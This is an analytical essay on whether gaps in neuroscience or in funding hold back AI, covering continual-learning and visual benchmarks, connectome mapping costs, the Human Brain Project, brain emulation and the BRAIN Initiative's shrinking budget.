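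*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tests how well the workarounds perform by giving a model a series of related problems, where information from earlier problems helps with later ones. In one series, the model answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. A model that learns these conventions needs fewer searches for each later question. Halfway through, the researchers reorganise the database, so the model has to detect that some of what it learned is now wrong.

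They scored each system by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

gain = (score with memory − score without memory) ÷ (best possible score − score without memory)

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves with memory, so a system that scored 40% without memory and 55% with it, out of a possible 100%, would have a gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context, had a gain of 25.4%. When the same model kept its own notes instead, the gain was 18.2%. ACE, a more elaborate memory system, cost the most to run and had a gain of 8.6%. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it after feedback showed that it was wrong.

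Asawa and colleagues tested models from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better. Still, their result is stronger evidence than the energy figures that current AI is missing something. The models failed to use most of the information already in their context, so a larger context would not obviously have helped.

Changing a model's weights as well as putting past attempts in its context helps a little. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a 9-billion-parameter model 109 tasks in four settings, such as repairing one company's database or one piece of software. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time with no memory, 49.4% with past attempts in its context, and 51.6% when reinforcement learning was added. With past attempts in its context, the model looked fewer things up, but it also often skipped checks that the new task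 needed. Reinforcement learning restored some of those checks, which may explain the further gain.

Retraining can work better than this for new facts. Inc. Russia reports on Synapse, a system from the Georgia Institute of Technology that writes practice articles and questions about new events and trains a model on them. The researchers invented events from 2030 to 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup, so that the answers could not already be in the models' training data. One model answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 54% for a rival method. But the retrained models were sometimes worse at recalling exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and searching a database worked better for those. That fits Gershman's idea of keeping facts in a separate store, though programmers were using databases long before he proposed it.

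### Easy questions that AI still gets wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures on questions that most people find easy. The test has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right repeatedly and on all the variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

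Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time and makes mistakes at random will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. A person who misread one picture in thirty would do about as well. Kelly and colleagues also built each group around a question that at least one AI model had already got wrong, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions.

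The pattern of mistakes is more informative. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. Similarly, in *TuringSpace* (2026), which tests models on interactive puzzles about three-dimensional scenes, misreading the picture caused 57.1% of failures, and misjudging depth was the leading cause for every model. Even when the models could see the results of their actions, misreading caused 85 of 129 failures. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people.

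AI does better than people on some visual tasks, though. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra beat people at judging which objects were closer to each other, by 94.2% to 87.2%, and at judging whether objects were within a given distance, by 85.6% to 71.3%. People and models answered different sets of questions, so the margins are rough. People were especially bad at updating their answers after something in the scene moved.

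Vision is an awkward case for the claim that missing neuroscience is the bottleneck, because neuroscientists probably understand the visual cortex better than any other part of the cortex. If ignorance of the brain held AI back, one might expect vision to be among AI's strengths. A defender of the claim can reply that engineers have not used most of what neuroscientists know. For example, Zador and colleagues point out that connections running back from higher visual areas to lower ones are at least as numerous as those running forward, so the brain can interpret a scene and then use that interpretation to re-examine the details. Most artificial networks instead pass an image through their layers once.

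Engineers are already reducing these errors without such loops, or with cruder ones. Since 2025, OpenAI's models have been able to crop and enlarge parts of an image while they reason. In TuringSpace, Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 153 of 375 attempts and GPT-6 Astra failed 97. Misreading accounted for 39 of the 56 extra failures, so models of broadly the same kind can evidently differ a lot in how well they see. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that leading models made significant progress on the exam in six months, which is much faster than neuroscience usually moves.

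### A missing principle or a falling cost

These results fit two readings. Zador and colleagues think each gap shows that current designs lack a principle the brain has. The alternative is that no principle is missing, and developers are narrowing the gaps with more data, better training and cheaper computing. The second reading fits energy use well and vision fairly well. Continual learning is the best candidate for a missing principle, since the leading models of early 2026 captured only a quarter of the possible gain from experience. Skill with objects may be another, but robots have far less training data than language models, so it is hard to tell whether they lack a principle or just data.

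A fair test would compare a brain-derived method with the best standard one, giving both the same data and computing power, including what each uses for replay, revising instructions and tuning. For continual learning, the standard method should combine long context, replay and retraining, because few developers would use plain training alone. Researchers would also need to remove the brain-derived part and check that the advantage disappears. They would have to repeat the comparison at several network sizes, since many ideas that help small networks don't help large ones.

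Winning such a test would show that neuroscience is useful, but only a large win would show that it is the bottleneck. Suppose a method from the brain matched the standard one with a tenth of the computing power. If computing power for training kept growing 4.5-fold a year, developers using the standard method would make up the tenfold difference in about 18 months. A brain-derived method would have to save far more than that, or do something the standard method could not do with any affordable amount of computing power.

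## Whether more money would supply the missing neuroscience

No method taken from the brain has yet saved AI developers that much computing power, possibly because nobody has paid for the research that would find one. If so, missing neuroscience is itself a funding problem, and the two sides of the dispute are making much the same complaint. But the missing knowledge includes both measurements and theory, and funding produces measurements far more reliably than it produces theory.

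### A billion-dollar institute

David Markowitz managed MICrONS, a five-year programme to map a piece of mouse brain, for IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. In *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, published in The Transmitter in late 2024, he argued that one of neuroscience's greatest recent achievements, the connectome of an adult fruit fly, almost didn't happen. The connectome maps all of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons and the connections between them. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus imaged the brain, IARPA paid for mapping tools, and the BRAIN Initiative, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), supported the data analysis. Markowitz says the three funders came together by chance.

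He wants a private institute that would employ hundreds of researchers and promote them for the impact of their work instead of the number of papers they publish. It would need at least $1 billion to start. Each of its main projects, such as recording every neuron in a brain during complex behaviour, would cost perhaps $100 million.

Markowitz expects the institute to support itself within ten years by founding companies. MICrONS researchers founded 12, which raised $170 million and have so far brought their owners $350 million through sales and similar deals. But a 20% stake in such companies would bring an institute $70 million, or 7% of its starting cost. IFP's *Mapping the brain for alignment* argues that private money is unlikely to pay for a connectome, because anyone can use an open map and no company can capture most of the benefit. It adds that university laboratories would run into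 grant cycles and tenure deadlines if they put dozens of engineers on a single five-year goal, which is the earlier complaint about impatient funders applied to brain research.

The weaker part of Markowitz's case is his claim that brain maps would lead to better AI. IARPA (2022) said MICrONS was meant to close the gap between machine learning and human performance by reverse-engineering the brain's algorithms. The programme's best-known result is a map of 200,000 cells and 500 million connections in the mouse's visual cortex, which is valuable to neuroscientists but is not a learning algorithm. Markowitz also predicted that his institute could map decision-making circuits in several species within five years and then use what it learned to build language models that reason better. Developers have since greatly improved the reasoning of language models without those maps.

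### What it costs to map a mouse brain

To make a connectome, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one, and people have to find and correct these errors. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) says this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches.

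In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* put the work at about 100,000 person-years. Schons now thinks three recent techniques would let a project map the whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

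The first is expansion microscopy. Ordinary light microscopes cannot separate details closer than about 200 nanometres, and many parts of a neuron are 10 or 20 times smaller. Researchers therefore soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies. The polymer swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly. If the tissue swells to 20 times its width, details 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart, and a light microscope can separate them. Its volume grows 8,000-fold, so a mouse brain of half a cubic centimetre would fill about 4 litres. Researchers can also stain expanded tissue to show which molecules are where, while electron microscopes produce only grey images.

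Protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes how the non-profit laboratory E11 Bio makes each neuron produce a random combination drawn from 18 proteins, which show up as different colours. This allows 262,144 (2¹⁸) combinations. About 270 of a mouse's neurons would share each one, but two fibres lying side by side would rarely match. When tracing software loses a fibre, it can search for the same barcode further along.

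The third technique is better automated tracing. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, which includes a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. For each proposed join between two fragments, the network tests whether the result looks like a real neuron. According to Schons, PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

The table puts the estimates on the same scale. The figures in the second and last mouse rows are totals divided by 70 million neurons.

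| Map | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|
| First worm connectome, 1986 | about $16,500 |
| Recent maps of small animals | about $100 |
| Mouse, proofreading alone, Schons's current figure | about $1,000 |
| Mouse, proofreading alone, Wellcome's estimate | $100–300 |
| Mouse, everything, if the total is $100 million | about $1.40 |

The fall from $16,500 to $100 has already happened, but the figure of $1.40 is a forecast. Even with 80 times less proofreading, Wellcome's estimate would fall only to between $88 million and $263 million, excluding imaging. Schons says elsewhere in the same essay that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. His lower figure probably requires barcodes and automated tracing to work well together across a whole brain, which nobody has tried.

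Even if his estimate were ten times too low, the project would cost $1 billion, far less than Wellcome expected three years earlier. Much of the improvement came from groups with long-term funding and a single technical goal, such as E11 Bio, which is funded by philanthropy. The funding argument is very strong for maps. Companies have helped too. In September 2026, after about four years of work, Google and Janelia published the connectome of a male fruit fly, including its nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date.

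### The Human Brain Project

The European Union's Human Brain Project had roughly the budget Markowitz asks for and fell far short of its original aim. It began in 2013 with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. Its founder, Henry Markram, had started the smaller Blue Brain project in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. In a 2012 article, Markram said the new goal was a complete simulation of the human brain, and the article gave 2020 as a possible date for digital brains.

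In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) blames the failure partly on management. More than 100 institutions took part, neuroscientists protested in open letters, and Markram lost the leadership in 2015. The project then turned partly to building databases and software for other researchers. Mineault quotes reviewers of a recent paper from the collaboration, who found the results solid but thought a much smaller part of the model would probably have produced them.

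Better managers would still have faced a scientific problem. The project set out to simulate details inside neurons that nobody had measured, often because the tools did not exist, and it never planned to measure them itself. The neuroscientist Matteo Carandini warned in 2014 that putting such details into a vast simulation was unlikely to reveal what the circuit computes.

Someone who blames funding can reply that the money went to the wrong stage of the work, and that a billion euros spent on measurement would have achieved more. That is plausible, but anyone who argues this accepts that a large budget doesn't help unless the people spending it already know roughly what to do first.

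### What a decade of large projects bought

Mineault compares results with plans that scientists wrote down in advance, which makes his essay a useful check. The plans come from *The Future of the Brain*, a 2014 collection in which leaders of several big projects described what they hoped to do.

The projects that set out to make catalogues did well. The Allen Institute in Seattle promised maps of the mouse brain's cell types, their shapes and connections, and recordings of how neurons respond to what an animal sees. It produced them, and anyone can download the data. Mineault concludes that a project with a detailed plan, a budget and an organisation behind it can generally reach its goals. Tools also improved even when the proposed method failed, because other researchers had learned from the proposal which abilities were worth having.

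He is less impressed by what neuroscientists do with the data. Most of their analytical methods resemble those of 2014, and turning findings into treatments is still hard. Gary Marcus had feared something like this when President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in 2013. Marcus told Science News, in *The Human Brainome Project*, that he was worried the initiative focused too much on developing tools.

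Funding produces brain maps more predictably than theories, partly because a funder can divide an atlas into regions and cell types, give each to a team and tell when the work is finished. Nobody can write a comparable plan for discovering how the cortex assigns credit. Theory is not especially expensive. An endowment of $1 billion that paid out 4% a year could support 200 theorists indefinitely at $200,000 a year each. Their work might well go faster than it does now, but no one could promise the funder a result by a certain date.

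Better data helps theorists reject wrong ideas. Researchers used the fly's wiring, plus an assumption about what the circuit was for, to predict how its visual neurons respond. But a single connectome records one dead brain at one moment, so it can't show which connections changed when the animal learned something. To find out, researchers would have to compare maps of many trained and untrained animals, so the price of later connectomes matters at least as much as the price of the first.

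### Copying a brain without understanding it

Whole brain emulation might avoid the need for a theory. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces the same behaviour as a brain through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. It contrasts this with a language model trained on a person's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or not.

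In principle, engineers could copy a brain piece by piece without knowing how it thinks. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study is encouraging because their simulated chip ran Donkey Kong even though neuroscience methods did not reveal how. But they knew exactly what each transistor did. Nobody understands neurons that well, and researchers disagree about whether a faithful copy would need only neurons and synapses or also hormones, other brain cells and individual molecules. If Gallistel is right that neurons store facts in molecules, a wiring map without those molecules would omit the memories.

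The copy would also have to learn. An emulation with fixed connections couldn't learn anything after the scan, so its builders would need the rules by which synapses change. Those rules are among the main things neuroscientists don't know. Emulation needs less theory than designing a mind from principles, but it still needs a good account of what single neurons and synapses do.

Existing models are a long way from this. In 2024 researchers at Berkeley used the fly connectome to build a model that responded to simulated sugar much as a fly's brain does when it feeds, and also reproduced grooming. They had to silence most of the virtual brain, and the model could not fly or learn. The same year a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a person has, on 14,000 graphics processors. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. The team had to guess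 the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells.

Activity is even harder to record than wiring. Schons estimates that researchers would need 14 billion measurements a second to follow every neuron in a mouse. The best optical methods follow about a million neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second, 1/700 of the number needed. Even in the worm, the best recordings capture only about half of its 302 neurons, and only while the animal can't move. For larger brains, researchers hope to work out each neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules, but Schons calls this approach speculative.

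He thinks that roughly $100 million could produce a good emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years. Funding this would make sense even for someone who doubts the larger goal. Researchers could remove one biological detail at a time and see whether the model still matched the animal, which would tell them what they have to measure in a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, so money could relieve a shortage of researchers.

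For a human brain, Schons guesses a cost of tens of billions of dollars and a date in the late 2040s. He says the cost could easily be ten times higher and the date 20 to 50 years later.

### The BRAIN Initiative's shrinking budget

The BRAIN Initiative is the main American public programme for this kind of work. Its budget fell from $680 million in 2023 to $402 million in 2024, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. The money comes partly from the regular NIH budget and partly from the 21st Century Cures Act, which set aside fixed sums for ten years.

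| Fiscal year (millions of dollars) | Regular budget | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |
| 2027, if Congress leaves the regular budget unchanged | 234 | 0 | 234 |

The 2026 increase therefore came mostly from a final, unusually large payment from a source that has now ended. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked for $468 million to make up the loss. Congress had not settled the matter by the autumn. It extended 2026 funding levels until 11 December 2026 (Lieberman, 2026, *Averting a Shutdown, Congress Punts Federal Spending Decisions to December*).

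Researchers may also get less from each dollar in the short run. The NIH now pays for some grants several years in advance, which leaves less for other applicants. A grant of $1 million a year for five years takes $5 million from this year's budget instead of $1 million. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill*, this contributed to a 37% fall in the number of neuroscience grants in 2025. The following August, the BRAIN Initiative announced a new programme for teams studying brain circuits, with 38 days to apply.

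These cuts make it more likely that useful brain research is going unfunded, but restoring the money would help AI only indirectly. Of the four priorities in the initiative's plan for the next decade, only NeuroAI is directly about AI. The other three concern databases, treatments and human neuroscience. In The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*, the neuroscientist J. Anthony Movshon questions how much the initiative can add to NeuroAI when companies already invest so heavily there. Neuroscience as a whole also receives substantial funding. The two largest NIH institutes for brain and mental disorders receive about $5 billion a year between them, most of it for health research.

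In July 2026 the White House proposed a "moonshot infrastructure" for mapping the connections in mammalian brains, mainly to help medicine. Several neuroscientists told The Transmitter that they feared it would take money from basic research (*Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics*). Jeff Lichtman of Harvard, who helped develop connectomics, pointed out that the field started at universities and would not exist if everyone had been trying to get rich. If total funding stays fixed, paying for the maps could leave less money for the researchers most likely to explain them.

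### Whether neuroscience could get there first

Even if funders paid tomorrow for everything neuroscientists have asked for, the work would take years. In December 2024, E11 Bio hoped to make a whole mouse connectome possible by the end of 2029. The NIH's mapping programme plans to cover about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Researchers would then have to find a principle in the data and build an AI system that uses it. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are even roughly right, AGI could arrive before 2028, too soon for large-scale brain mapping to contribute. But if AI progress stalls on a problem like continual learning, neuroscientists could have decades to find something useful.

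AI is already making brain research faster, most obviously in proofreading, but Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole process. Tissue takes time to preserve, expand and stain, and animals take time to grow and learn. Suppose a project needs six years of laboratory work and four years of analysis. If AI made the analysis 100 times faster, the project would still take just over six years. To cut that to about three years, AI would also have to halve the laboratory work, perhaps by planning better experiments or running robots around the clock.

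Theory has no such physical limit. The Allen Institute's recordings, the MICrONS map and two fly connectomes are already public, and an AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis might find patterns in them that people have missed. AI could change the answer most by supplying theory, which the large projects have found hardest to buy. It might fail if the data doesn't contain enough information to tell a right theory from a wrong one, but it could still help choose the next measurement.

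Researchers could make that measurement on part of a brain. The MICrONS sample was about a five-hundredth of a mouse brain. If a complete map did cost $100 million, a piece of that size would cost around $200,000 at the same rate. A laboratory could then compare 50 pieces of hippocampus, from trained and untrained mice, for $10 million. This comparison would be a much more direct way to study how brains keep learning, and it could start years before anyone finished mapping a whole mouse brain.
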